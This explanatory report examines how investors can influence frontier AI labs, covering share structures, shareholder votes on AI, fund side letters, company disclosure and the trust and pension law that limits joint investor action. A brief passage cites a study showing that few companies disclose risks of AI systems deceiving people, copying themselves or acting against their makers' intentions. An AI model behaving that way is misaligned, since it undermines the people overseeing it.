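| Lab | Status in early December 2026 | How an outside investor gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a listed company | Buys Alphabet shares |
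| xAI | Part of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 | Buys SpaceX shares |
| Anthropic | Listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 | Buys Anthropic's Class A shares |
| OpenAI | Private, with a listing expected in 2027 | Joins a funding round, backs a venture fund, or buys shares in an owner such as SoftBank |

OpenAI sent a confidential draft prospectus to the American regulator in June. In August its finance chief told staff that it would be a public company in 2027, according to *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (Financial Express, 2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" because of the work still to do on safety, according to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026). OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, so it can afford to wait.

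The federal rule that lets investors file shareholder proposals does not cover private companies such as OpenAI. Private companies also hold shareholder votes, but often in writing, without a public meeting. They don't have to publish accounts. Delaware law lets shareholders inspect some company records if they have a proper purpose, though start-ups often get investors to waive this right.

The public learned much more about Anthropic from its prospectus when it listed. The company disclosed that it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so a lab has to be more careful with safety claims there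 than in a blog post. But the listing rules don't specifically require a lab to publish its tests for dangerous capabilities.

### What shareholders can decide at Anthropic

Family offices and fund investors currently have very little influence over private AI labs. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes, which gives them control over the election of the other three and over shareholder proposals generally, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. As Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the prospectus warns that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote.

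A larger stake does not necessarily give an investor more influence. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic, but Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares, held mainly by business partners like these, that has no votes except where the law requires them.

Ordinary shareholders would have more influence in two situations. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote their special share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. A vote on, say, outside safety audits would then depend on ordinary shareholders, although this would take a serious disagreement among the founders. The special share also lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. Shareholders could then pass proposals and choose a minority of the board, but directors would serve staggered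 three-year terms, so replacing them would be slow. The trust's power to elect the majority of the board does not expire.

The listing has given small investors the power to sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting their duties under its status as a public benefit corporation. The directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of the people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. Under Delaware law, shareholders who sue to enforce this duty must together own 2% of the shares at a private company, but at a listed one $2 million worth is enough. At the offering price, 2% of Anthropic would cost about $22 billion. The Ford Foundation's stake was worth about $150 million in June, well above the $2 million minimum. Winning would be hard, because courts defer to directors who inform themselves and have no conflict of interest.

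Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on the day of the listing to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe, and not to "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon business opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, even at a cost to shareholders in the near term, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Investors who want caution may welcome both statements, but they have no vote to enforce them.

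### OpenAI, and some investors who got their way

The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board, so even SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor that owns about 13% of the company according to Antena 3, cannot elect a director. In October 2025, OpenAI promised the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, when making decisions about safety and security.

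Investors have had considerable influence at OpenAI even without formal power. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. Venture investors lobbied for his return, and nearly all the employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

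In 2025 SoftBank led a $40 billion funding round for OpenAI, on terms that would have cut the round to $20 billion if OpenAI had not reorganised its for-profit business by the end of the year. OpenAI finished in October. The reorganisation removed the old limits on how much investors could earn. OpenAI's managers wanted the change too, so SoftBank's terms were not the only cause, but the risk of losing $20 billion gave them a strong reason to hurry.

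In both cases OpenAI risked losing something it could not easily replace. The investors wanted Altman back or a better claim on profits, and neither Microsoft nor SoftBank was asking for more caution. The same pressure could work for safety if an investor with enough to withhold chose to apply it. Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic but supply much of its computing capacity, and Anthropic would consider a threat to delay chips sooner than a letter from a family with $10 million in the company.

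### Reaching a lab through a venture fund

Most asset owners with a stake in a private lab hold it through a fund. Suppose a pension fund commits $50 million to a $1 billion venture fund as a limited partner. The manager collects the money in stages over several years and invests $100 million of the fund in a lab valued at $965 billion, as Anthropic was in its last private round. The venture fund then owns about 0.01% of the lab. The pension fund's share of that stake is worth $5 million, or about 0.0005% of the lab.

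Even the managers have limited influence at this stage. Anthropic raised $65 billion in that round, which Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led, according to ABC Money's *Anthropic IPO Filing Edges Closer as $965bn AI Giant Submits S-1 Draft* (2026). The co-leaders included Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC and ICONIQ, which manages money for wealthy technology families. Together, the round's investors bought less than 7% of the company.

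A limited partner's best chance to ask a fund for special terms is before signing its main contract. Investors already add side letters to that contract to get lower fees, extra reporting and religious or ethical restrictions, and they could ask for terms on AI in much the same way.

| Term | What it might require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | The manager lists the AI developers in the fund and any serious incidents it learns of | The lab may have told the manager in confidence |
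| Right to be excused | The investor can sit out a deal with, for example, a lab that publishes no safety policy | The fund can still make the deal with other investors' money |
| Exclusion | The fund may not buy such a lab at all | Every other investor has to live with the restriction |
| Duty to engage | The manager asks about safety testing before it invests | A manager with a tiny stake may get no answer |
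| Most-favoured-nation clause | The investor can adopt terms that the manager gave to others | It often covers only investors that committed the same amount or less |

After signing the fund's contract, a limited partner can forfeit part of its investment if it refuses to pay for a deal it dislikes, unless it has a right to be excused. It usually can't sell its interest without the manager's consent. Its next real chance to influence the manager comes when the manager raises a new fund, typically two to four years later, and threatening not to invest again only works if the manager needs the money. In 2003 Sequoia shut the University of Michigan out of its new funds because public-records law might have forced the university to reveal how Sequoia's investments were doing. A manager willing to lose a large endowment over disclosure is unlikely to accept strict AI terms from a small endowment.

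A fund can also give its shares directly to its investors after a company lists. If Anthropic's venture backers do this, some pension funds and families will hold voting shares in a lab for the first time. Most existing holders have to wait up to 180 days before selling, and those with more than 0.5% of the company have to wait up to a year.

### The Project Liberty Institute's talks with investors

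The most ambitious attempt to get limited partners to discuss AI comes from the Project Liberty Institute, part of an organisation founded by the property billionaire Frank McCourt. The institute's *Responsible AI and Data Take Center Stage* (2025) reports 18 months of discussions with more than 60 limited partners representing over $5 trillion. Omidyar Network and VentureESG, a network of more than 500 venture funds and limited partners, helped to convene them.

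The discussions were meant to give investors practical frameworks for backing AI and data companies responsibly. At a London conference in September 2025, limited partners held their own session to review the process and plan next steps. Speakers came from the asset manager L&G, Omidyar Network and Cambridge Associates, which advises pension funds, endowments and family offices on choosing funds.

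By June 2026 the institute and its partners had engaged more than 200 limited partners and venture firms, which together represent over $6 trillion in capital, according to Project Liberty Institute (2026). Only a small fraction of that can be in AI start-ups. The original 60 or so participants represented an average of more than $80 billion each, about thirty times the net worth of the average family in the UBS survey, so very large institutions must account for nearly all the money.

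The institute also worked with VentureESG and a second network, ImpactVC, to survey venture capital firms. Nine in ten firms saw a financial opportunity in "responsible AI" products, but many complained of a lack of shared definitions and practical frameworks. The published summary gives no sample size. It is also easy for firms to say yes to this question, because they can invest in a privacy start-up and still back a frontier lab.

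Neither announcement reports that any investor promised to vote, withhold money or put AI terms in a side letter. The emphasis has moved towards what investors could profitably buy. The institute argues that talking about risk won't shift much capital unless investors also see something to invest in, which is probably true of venture capitalists. But products that give people more control over their data do little to stop a lab from losing control of a model, and neither summary mentions catastrophic risk.

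### What happened to the investors who cared about safety

Jaan Tallinn had the best chance of any private investor to make the labs more careful. He was an early investor in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million, in 2021. He had money, technical knowledge and a long record of paying for safety research, and he invested when both companies were small.

In February 2026 Tallinn told a meeting in New Delhi that private investors now have little influence over the leading labs, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). He said the labs were moving toward stock market listings and could replace any money an investor withheld. Eileen Donahoe, a former American diplomat who runs an investment firm, had argued at the same event for giving investors a meaningful role.

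The size of the funding rounds supports Tallinn's view. If he had pulled out in 2021, Anthropic would have had to find a new lead investor. Withholding the same $124 million from the $65 billion round in 2026 would have reduced it by 0.2%. By the end of September, Anthropic had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, and in November it raised another $107 billion from the public and six technology companies.

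Safety-minded investors also lacked control when labs were smaller, so replaceable money can't be the whole explanation. Tallinn no longer had a stake in DeepMind to use as influence after its owners sold it to Google in 2014. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, professed great concern about AI risk and put $500 million into Anthropic in 2022, then an enormous sum for the company. Amodei has said that he gave Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and kept him off the board. That looks wise, given that Bankman-Fried later went to prison for fraud, but it means that even the largest investment of Anthropic's early years came with no formal influence.

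It is hard to tell whether Tallinn's own investment changed Anthropic. The founders had left OpenAI over safety concerns before he invested, so they would probably have built a company with a safety team and a public-benefit purpose anyway. His money may have let them turn down investors who cared less about safety. It also helped start another competitor in what he described in New Delhi as a cut-throat race towards superintelligence.

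Seven months later, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all called for slower AI development. Financial Express attributes the rise in public concern to warnings from researchers, including one who had just resigned from Anthropic and accused it of acting irresponsibly. Investors responded by selling, and SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% on the next trading day, Antena 3 reported. An asset owner who wants labs to slow down has to deal with co-investors who lose money when they do.

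## Have votes and engagement changed what AI companies do?

No shareholder proposal on AI had succeeded by August 2026, according to *Investor Expectations and Company Disclosures on Governance of AI* (2026), a review by the corporate governance consultancy Sodali. A failed proposal can still have an effect if the vote is large enough to worry the directors or if the company privately agrees to part of the request. Investors have won some disclosure and some changes to boards in this way. Companies that run their AI systems differently because an investor asked them to are much harder to find.

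### The record by year

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, the three companies that receive most of them, fell from 21.4% of the vote in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). The number of these proposals reached double digits for the first time in 2026.

ISS, the other dominant proxy adviser, found a similar fall across American companies. Mishra's *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* reports that average support dropped from 10.4% in the first half of 2025 to 7.8% in the first half of 2026. Investors filed 18 AI proposals in the 2026 period, and 13 reached a ballot. Majority Action also counted 18 proposals, but for 2025 and by its own definition, so the matching totals don't show that activity held steady.

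An earlier study for Morningstar Sustainalytics, *Investor Views on AI Oversight* (Stewart and Meng, 2025), found much higher support. The 15 AI resolutions it covered, at American companies between December 2023 and February 2025, averaged 30%, almost double the 16% for 400 resolutions on environmental and social subjects. Sodali still cited the "nearly double" comparison in August 2026, but it no longer holds. In the first half of 2026, AI proposals received less support than environmental and social proposals overall, which averaged 9.7%. Excluding the many proposals from opponents of environmental and social investing, which hardly anyone supports, that average was 15.2%, about twice the figure for AI.

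### Why the averages differ

Stewart and Meng counted only the votes of independent shareholders, excluding founders, executives, directors and strategic investors. At Meta's 2024 meeting, 54% of the independent vote supported a report on AI misinformation, but the proposal lost with 17% of the total vote. Average support for the 15 resolutions was 30% among independent shareholders and about 20% among all shareholders.

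The choice of companies also matters. Netflix (43%) and Apple (38%) raise Stewart and Meng's average, and neither is in the Glass Lewis sample. Stewart and Meng's six 2024 resolutions at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta averaged 14%, counting all votes, and none got more than 19%. Glass Lewis, which counts proposals that concern AI only indirectly, must therefore have included other proposals to reach 21.4%. The fall since 2024 may be less steep than it appears from the headline figures.

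ISS used an even broader definition in *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (Mishra, 2025). It included proposals that were only "implicitly" about AI because the company had made AI a core part of its business. A request for climate targets could count if it went to Microsoft.

Proposals on unpopular topics can pull down average support. In 2025, a proposal for Alphabet to report on discrimination in generative AI got about 0.5%, based on vote counts that the data site Equibles reproduces from the company's filing. In 2026, a proposal for a workers' advisory council on AI at Amazon got 0.001%. If ten proposals average 7.6% and one of them got almost nothing, the other nine averaged 8.4%.

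Comparing the same request from one year to the next avoids most of these problems.

| Request | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet: act on AI misinformation | 18% | No vote | 9.3% |
| Alphabet: put AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 7% | No vote | 3.7% |
| Alphabet: report on the data used for AI | No vote | 12.3% | 12.2% |
| Meta: report on the data used for AI | – | 9.9% | 10.2% |
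| Amazon: report on how data centres affect climate targets | – | 20.1% | 18.4% |

Support for the three requests that came up in both 2025 and 2026 changed little between those years, so average support fell in 2026 mostly because the mix of proposals changed. But the two requests that go back to 2024 have lost about half their support since then.

Mishra suggests that support may have fallen because some investors fear a political backlash, because more proposals now tell companies exactly what to do, and because better disclosure has made some requests unnecessary. The vote totals don't show whether investors had become afraid to ask or had already got much of what they wanted.

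### Alphabet's vote on AI data

Alphabet's shareholder meeting on 5 June 2026 shows how much dual-class shares can hide the way outside shareholders vote. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, asked the company to report every year on the risks that improper use of outside data in its AI poses to public welfare and to Alphabet's finances.

Alphabet has three classes of share, according to its *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). The 5.82 billion Class A shares have one vote each. The 836 million Class B shares, which belong mainly to the founders, have ten votes each. The 5.46 billion Class C shares have no vote, so a pension fund that holds only those can write to the board but can't vote.

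An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a firm that sells filing data, takes the totals from the company's report of the results. Shareholders cast 1.51 billion votes for the proposal, out of 12.370 billion for, against or abstaining:

1.51 ÷ 12.370 = 12.2%

(Glass Lewis gives 12.3%, apparently because it leaves out abstentions.)

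Alphabet doesn't publish results by share class, so the outside shareholders' view has to be an estimate. The usual method is to assume that every Class B share voted against the proposal and then to remove those votes:

- Class B votes: 835,779,041 × 10 = 8.358 billion
- votes left: 12.370 − 8.358 = 4.012 billion
- support among those votes: 1.51 ÷ 4.012 = 37.6%

The analysis calls this method conservative, but it gives the highest figure that the totals allow. The figure would be lower if some Class B holders didn't vote, because more of the votes against the proposal would then have come from Class A. It would also be lower if some Class B holders voted for the proposal, since Class A would then account for fewer of the 1.51 billion votes in favour.

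It is still mostly reasonable to assume that all Class B shares were voted against the proposal. Directors and executives hold 92.2% of them, and the board had recommended a vote against. The other 7.8% carry about 0.65 billion votes. If the holders of those shares didn't vote, support among Class A shares was about 32%. If they all voted in favour, which seems unlikely, it was about 21%. The proposal would have failed by any of these counts, but directors would find it harder to ignore support from a third of their outside shareholders than from an eighth of the total vote.

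The same figures show how little outside shareholders can do without the founders. A proposal backed by every Class A vote cast at the meeting and opposed by every Class B vote would have received 32.4%. A proposal to give every share one vote received 31.1%, almost that maximum, or 95.9% with Class B votes excluded.

| Alphabet proposal, June 2026 | Who filed it | All votes | Without Class B (estimate) |
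|---|---|---|---|
| Report on the data used for AI | National Legal and Policy Center | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Outside assessment of AI misinformation | Vancity Investment Management | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | SHARE, for a church pension plan | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use and AI | Inspire Investing | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| One vote for every share | NorthStar's pension plan and Mercy Investment | 31.1% | 95.9% |

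Amazon has no special class of founders' shares, so its voting results need much less correction. A proposal at Amazon on climate and data centres got 18.4% of the vote, against 7.4% for a similar one at Alphabet. Excluding the founders' Class B shares raises Alphabet's figure to an estimated 22.6%, so its outside shareholders were probably at least as supportive as Amazon's.

### Support from left and right

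Conservative groups filed both the most popular of Alphabet's four AI proposals, on data, and the least popular. Two other proposals from conservative groups, on viewpoint diversity and content moderation, each won less than 0.7% of the vote excluding Class B shares, so most supporters of the data proposal must have liked the request itself, not just the filer's politics.

The group's arguments would also appeal to people well outside its usual audience, such as left-leaning privacy campaigners. It complained about copyright, the tracking of people who were browsing privately, and Alphabet's ties to American intelligence agencies. Pension funds could probably find some allies on AI on the other side of American politics, provided the request is narrow enough.

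### Which managers supported the proposals

Among the 35 asset managers in Stewart and Meng's study, the 20 American managers supported 30% of the AI resolutions on average, and the 15 European managers supported 77%.

| | American managers | European managers |
|---|---|---|
| Average support | 30% | 77% |
| Most supportive | MFS, Fidelity and Principal, each above 70% | Allianz Global Investors, Amundi, Candriam and Nordea, all 100% |
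| Least supportive | Dimensional, Dodge & Cox, Goldman Sachs, State Street and Vanguard, all 0% | Fidelity International, Norges Bank Investment Management and Schroders, each 40% to 60% |

BlackRock supported one of the 15 resolutions. These averages give every manager equal weight, but companies count votes by shares, so a refusal by Vanguard affects the result far more than one by Dodge & Cox. A pension fund that let Vanguard vote its shares would have supported none of the 15 resolutions.

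Managers that explained a vote against usually said that the company's policies or disclosures were already good enough, or that the request was too specific or burdensome. None said AI was unimportant. When a shareholder asked Alphabet in 2024 to add AI to its audit committee's charter, BlackRock voted against, saying that policies were already in place. Aberdeen supported it because the charter already listed other major risks, so adding AI would be a small change.

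Managers in the same coalition can still vote differently. Among the leaders of the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI, Amundi and Candriam supported every AI resolution they voted on, while Fidelity International supported about half. Norges Bank Investment Management, which has detailed expectations on AI, supported a similar share. Either investor may prefer to talk to a company before voting against its board, but a company that knows this has less to fear from the talks.

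The gap between American and European managers is even wider on other subjects. European managers' support for the more popular sustainability resolutions has stayed above 90%, while American managers' support fell from 42% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, according to Morningstar. Several European asset owners are now looking for ways to have votes cast according to their own views.

### Who should get credit for Alphabet's risk committee?

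In October 2025, Alphabet's board created a Risk and Compliance Committee. Eight months later, only 3.7% of shareholder votes supported SHARE's request that the audit committee formally oversee AI. By then, investors may already have won most of what they wanted. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* roughly agrees, describing SHARE's proposal as the only one that could be said to have influenced the company, though before the vote.

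Court papers point to a different cause. In December 2021, two public pension funds, one for Detroit's police and firefighters and one for Bucks County employees, filed lawsuits against Alphabet's leaders that became a single derivative case. In such a case, shareholders sue a company's leaders on the company's behalf, and any benefit goes to the company. The funds argued that the leaders had exposed the company to antitrust cases over its search, advertising and Android businesses. The defendants denied this.

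The parties agreed on the substance of a settlement in March 2025. Alphabet would create the new committee and spend at least $500 million on compliance over up to ten years, according to its *Notice of Pendency and Proposed Settlement of Derivative Action*. The terms listed in the notice don't mention AI. In July, Alphabet told the court that the committee did not yet exist and that the settlement would require the company to create it (Alphabet, *Defendants' Response to Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing*, 2025). The judge gave final approval on 30 September, according to Law360's *In re Alphabet, Inc., Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, and the board set up the committee in October.

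Two pension funds therefore changed Alphabet's board, but through an antitrust lawsuit that took nearly four years. A shareholder proposal on AI oversight got only 7% of the vote in June 2024, before the final round of mediation. Alphabet may have had that vote in mind, but the legal settlement is enough to explain the committee. The settlement is also easier to enforce than a vote. The court kept the power to oversee how Alphabet carries it out, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025).

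Alphabet has since cited the committee, which met once in 2025, to defend its oversight of AI. In a letter to shareholders, the chair described it as a response to changing risks, including those of generative AI, and did not mention the lawsuit. In opposing SHARE's proposal, the board said the committee helps it oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, "including those related to AI, as needed".

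SHARE saw the reorganisation as a step backwards because, it said, the new committee charters dropped a duty to oversee civil and human rights that Alphabet had added in 2020. The board replied that the charters' broad categories cover such risks and that the full board oversees AI. If SHARE is right about the charters, the reform gave Alphabet a risk committee but removed one of the few written duties that human rights investors could cite.

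Glass Lewis attributes the low vote to investors' reluctance to overrule a board without a clear problem to fix, and perhaps to worries about overloading audit committees. The new committee probably also lost SHARE some votes, because it gave managers that had accepted Alphabet's existing structure in 2024 another reason to do so.

### Results of private talks

A company may concede more in a private meeting than it would after losing a vote, but outsiders rarely learn what happened. The Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI reports more than most. The World Benchmarking Alliance measures the coalition's progress by its membership, which has grown from 44 to 78, and by how readily companies respond to investors, but companies can respond promptly without changing what they do.

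A negotiated withdrawal of a shareholder proposal is better evidence of influence, because the investor gives up a public vote in return for something. The AFL-CIO reached such agreements with Disney and Comcast, and SHARE says Comcast has since made a board committee responsible for AI. The agreement may have led to that, but many companies without such an agreement have done the same.

Investors withdrew 54 environmental and social proposals in the first half of 2026, down from 132 a year earlier, Mishra reports. Fewer filings explain much of the fall, but the share of proposals withdrawn also dropped, from 27% to 20%. Mishra attributes this to companies expecting low votes and seeing less reason to bargain. Only five of the 18 AI proposals filed in 2026 failed to reach a ballot, and companies probably excluded some of those, so investors can't have made many deals on AI by withdrawing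 proposals.

There may be other deals that nobody has announced. American regulators stopped ruling on companies' requests to exclude shareholder proposals, which seems to have pushed some investors to negotiate before publicly filing anything. The change also strengthened the companies' position. Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025, and four of them still went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote.

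Asset managers are asking companies for more on AI even as their votes for AI proposals decline. Of the 65 managers Sodali reviewed, 26 had published explicit expectations on AI governance, and another 15 described talks with companies about it. Yet only four of the 30 largest companies on the London market said anything about their directors' AI skills, and 13 mentioned AI training for the board. About six in ten said they had an AI policy, but they usually gave too little detail to judge it.

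### What companies disclose

The broadest evidence on company disclosure comes from the AI Company Data Initiative. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) puts figures on the gap between companies' plans for AI and their controls on it, based on 2,972 companies:

| What companies reported | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
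| A strategy that follows a formal AI governance framework | 13% |
| A policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| No impact assessment of any kind for AI | 72% |

About 1,300 companies publicly reported an AI strategy, but fewer than 370 reported a policy on human oversight. Among those that followed a formal framework, 53% named the European Union's AI Act. Legislators may have influenced these companies more than investors did, although a company can also cite a law because investors asked which rules it follows.

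The researchers used a language model to read each company's public documents and record only what the company stated explicitly. People checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their answers. Where the documents were unclear, the researchers recorded "insufficient information". A bank that carefully tests its lending model but never writes about it would look the same in the data as a bank that doesn't test at all, and a company with a good published policy that its staff ignore would look better than both.

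The figures also can't show whether investors had any effect, because there is no earlier year to compare them with and investors helped choose the sample. Ten investors with $1.2 trillion support the initiative and encourage companies they own to take part, and each can nominate up to 100 companies. If the nominated companies disclosed more, their size or sector might explain it just as well as the investors' attention.

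A proper test would compare two similar groups of companies, only one of which heard from investors, before and after that contact. Research on carbon emissions comes close. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study which found that listed British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after Britain required them to report those emissions. Disclosure can therefore change conduct, but these companies were legally required to report a physical quantity that others could compare, whereas most AI proposals ask for a voluntary report, largely in words.

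### Nothing yet on frontier model safety

Companies disclose least about the dangers that experts consider most severe. Saeri and colleagues searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies for 24 kinds of AI risk. Thirty-two of the 100 largest acknowledged none of these risks. Almost no company mentioned dangerous capabilities, such as an AI system's ability to deceive people or copy itself, or the risk that competition would lead developers to neglect safety.

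Even among developers of general-purpose AI, which bear the most responsibility for these risks, 85% acknowledged the familiar risk of discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against their makers' intentions. The study covers only companies that were publicly traded at the end of 2025, so it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic.

None of the votes, agreements or committees described here changed how a frontier lab tests, secures or releases a model. The nearest attempt was Vancity's proposal for an outside assessment of what more Alphabet could do about AI misinformation. The proposal concerned Google DeepMind's models, but its subject was misinformation, though the assessor might have noticed other weaknesses in them.

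In its reply, Alphabet cited safety work it was already doing as a reason to reject the proposal. It said that Gemini 3 had gone through the company's most comprehensive safety evaluations so far, that one of its teams had run more than 350 exercises in 2025 to find weaknesses, and that it worked with independent evaluators such as Apollo Research. Investors could use these statements to ask better questions, such as what the evaluators found and whether they could delay a release.

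Public shareholders have had little chance to try this at the other frontier labs, whose shares the public could not buy until mid-2026. They can try again at Alphabet, which will accept shareholder proposals for its 2027 meeting until 25 December 2026.

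## What does the law allow investors to do together?

Investors in the United States, Britain and the European Union can lawfully share research on AI companies, question them together and jointly ask them to disclose more. Agreeing to make the companies slow down is much riskier, especially under American competition law. No court has ruled on joint investor action over AI, so the closest precedents concern coal, advertising and an airline's retirement plans.

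### Pension trustees in the United States

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) covers most private-sector pension plans in the United States. It requires trustees to act solely in their members' interest to provide them with benefits, and the Supreme Court held in *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014) that "benefits" means financial benefits. Trustees may therefore consider any harm from AI that could affect the plan's investments, including harm that one holding does to others, but they can't accept lower returns to protect the public.

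In the earlier example of safety testing, a plan that owned 0.1% of every company would gain $18 million, so its trustees would have a lawful reason to ask for the tests. But if households bore most of the harm, the tests would leave the plan worse off, and trustees could not ask for them just because the public would benefit.

Trustees can also be sued over how their asset manager votes. In 2023 a pilot sued American Airlines because BlackRock, which managed money for its retirement plans, had used the plans' shares to support environmental and social causes. Judge Reed O'Connor ruled in January 2025 that the airline had breached its duty of loyalty by letting BlackRock's aims influence the plans. It had not breached its duty of prudence, because it had followed normal industry practice, according to *Spence v. American Airlines, Inc* (2025), the final judgment of the U.S. District Court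 for the Northern District of Texas.

The judge awarded no damages because the pilot could not prove that the plans had lost money. But the judge banned voting for non-financial purposes and ordered the airline to appoint committee members with no ties to BlackRock or similar managers, according to Bloomberg Government's *American Airlines Judgment Leaves Room for More ESG 401(k) Suits*. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance.) The Climate Litigation Database's *Spence v. American Airlines, Inc* records that the airline also had to pay about $4.6 million in legal fees.

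By February 2026, O'Connor's court was still the only one to have ruled on the substance of ESG investing under ERISA, according to Willkie's *Spence v. American Airlines* (2026). Groom Law Group's *Executive Order Directs DOL To Rewrite ERISA Proxy Voting Rules* (2025) calls the court's reasoning novel and arguably inconsistent with established law. O'Connor objected to non-financial aims pursued for their own sake. Even if other courts follow his reasoning, a plan that votes for better AI oversight to protect its returns has a reasonable defence, provided it recorded that reason at the time.

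The Department of Labor, which enforces ERISA, proposed tighter rules in November 2026. They would require trustees to act for the exclusive purpose of "maximizing" members' financial interests. The current regulation only forbids trustees to put other aims first. Since 1994, trustees have been able to use a social benefit to choose between two investments that are equally good for the plan. The proposal would end this practice, which even the department's stricter 2020 rule did not end, according to K&L Gates' *DOL Takes Another Swing At ESG* (2026). Trustees could still consider ESG factors relevant to risk and return, as National Law Review's *DOL Proposes Changes to ERISA Investment Rules* explains. The public has 60 days to comment, so the rule could not take effect before 2027.

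Taken literally, a duty to maximise returns could even require a fund to free ride, since each of the fifty funds in the earlier example could gain $10,000 by leaving the joint effort. A court would probably not punish trustees over a sum that depends on a guess about the chance of success, but a cautious lawyer might still advise a pension fund to let others pay.

The department's main argument is that vague permission to consider other goals gives managers a pretext to pursue politics with workers' savings. This worry is reasonable because members of a workplace plan often disagree about politics and can't easily move their money. The rule is harder to defend for serious dangers whose cost nobody can estimate. Trustees who can't estimate the cost of an AI catastrophe, for example, may find it safer to leave it out of their records.

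ERISA does not cover public pension funds, which follow state law. In 2023, Florida passed one of the strictest of these laws. It allows public funds to consider only "pecuniary" factors, meaning those expected to affect risk or return, both when they invest and when they vote. Florida's State Board of Administration has nevertheless adopted one of the country's broadest rules for voting on AI, so opposition to ESG does not necessarily stop a fund from questioning a board about AI.

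Texas blacklisted BlackRock in 2022 over its supposed hostility to oil and gas. *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026) reports that the company has since won back the state's Republican leaders while investing in data centres and the gas plants that power them. An asset manager that pressed companies to build fewer data centres might lose those leaders' goodwill, even if it had sound financial reasons.

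### Trustees in Britain and the European Union

British pension trustees have somewhat more discretion. In *Cowan v Scargill* (1985), a judge held that members' best interests are normally their best financial interests. In 2014 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, concluded that trustees may also act on non-financial concerns if they have good reason to think that members share them and if doing so does not risk significant financial harm to the fund.

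A British fund could use these legal tests to count its members' survival as one of their interests, which would be difficult under ERISA's focus on financial benefits. It could then ask a lab for better safety testing even if the financial case was weak. But it would struggle to justify supporting a long pause in AI development that was likely to cost the fund a lot of money.

Pension fund members can't easily force trustees to act. Two members of the Universities Superannuation Scheme sued its directors over its fossil fuel investments, and in 2023 the Court of Appeal refused to let the case go ahead. A member who thinks a fund is ignoring AI risk would probably face the same difficulty.

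European Union law encourages joint action the most. Under a 2016 directive, member states must let workplace pension funds consider the long-term effects of their investments on environmental, social and governance factors. A 2017 directive requires institutional investors to publish a policy on how they engage with companies, including how they cooperate with other shareholders, or explain why they have none. Trustees must still invest prudently in their members' long-term interest, and national laws differ, but a Dutch or Danish fund doesn't have to treat cooperation in itself as legally suspect.

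### Charity law

Foundations have more freedom, because the law lets them consider their charitable purpose when they invest. Nearly every American state has adopted a model law that requires charities to invest prudently and to consider, among other things, whether an asset has special value to their mission. The federal government imposes a 10% tax on investments that put a private foundation's charitable work at risk. In 2015 the IRS confirmed that foundations may weigh their mission and need not choose the investments with the highest returns. The tax was never much of an obstacle to Ford's $5 million purchase of Anthropic shares, which was far too small to endanger the foundation's work.

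An investment made mainly for charitable reasons, with no significant aim of making money, can also count towards the 5% that a foundation must spend each year. A cheap loan to a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities could qualify. It would be much harder to argue that buying shares in a fast-growing lab is mainly charitable.

Under US tax law, a private foundation that earmarks a grant for lobbying Congress on an AI law must pay a tax of 20% of the grant. It can fund non-partisan research on the same law, or give general support to a charity that also lobbies, without paying the tax. Foundations can therefore support most AI policy work if they word their grants carefully.

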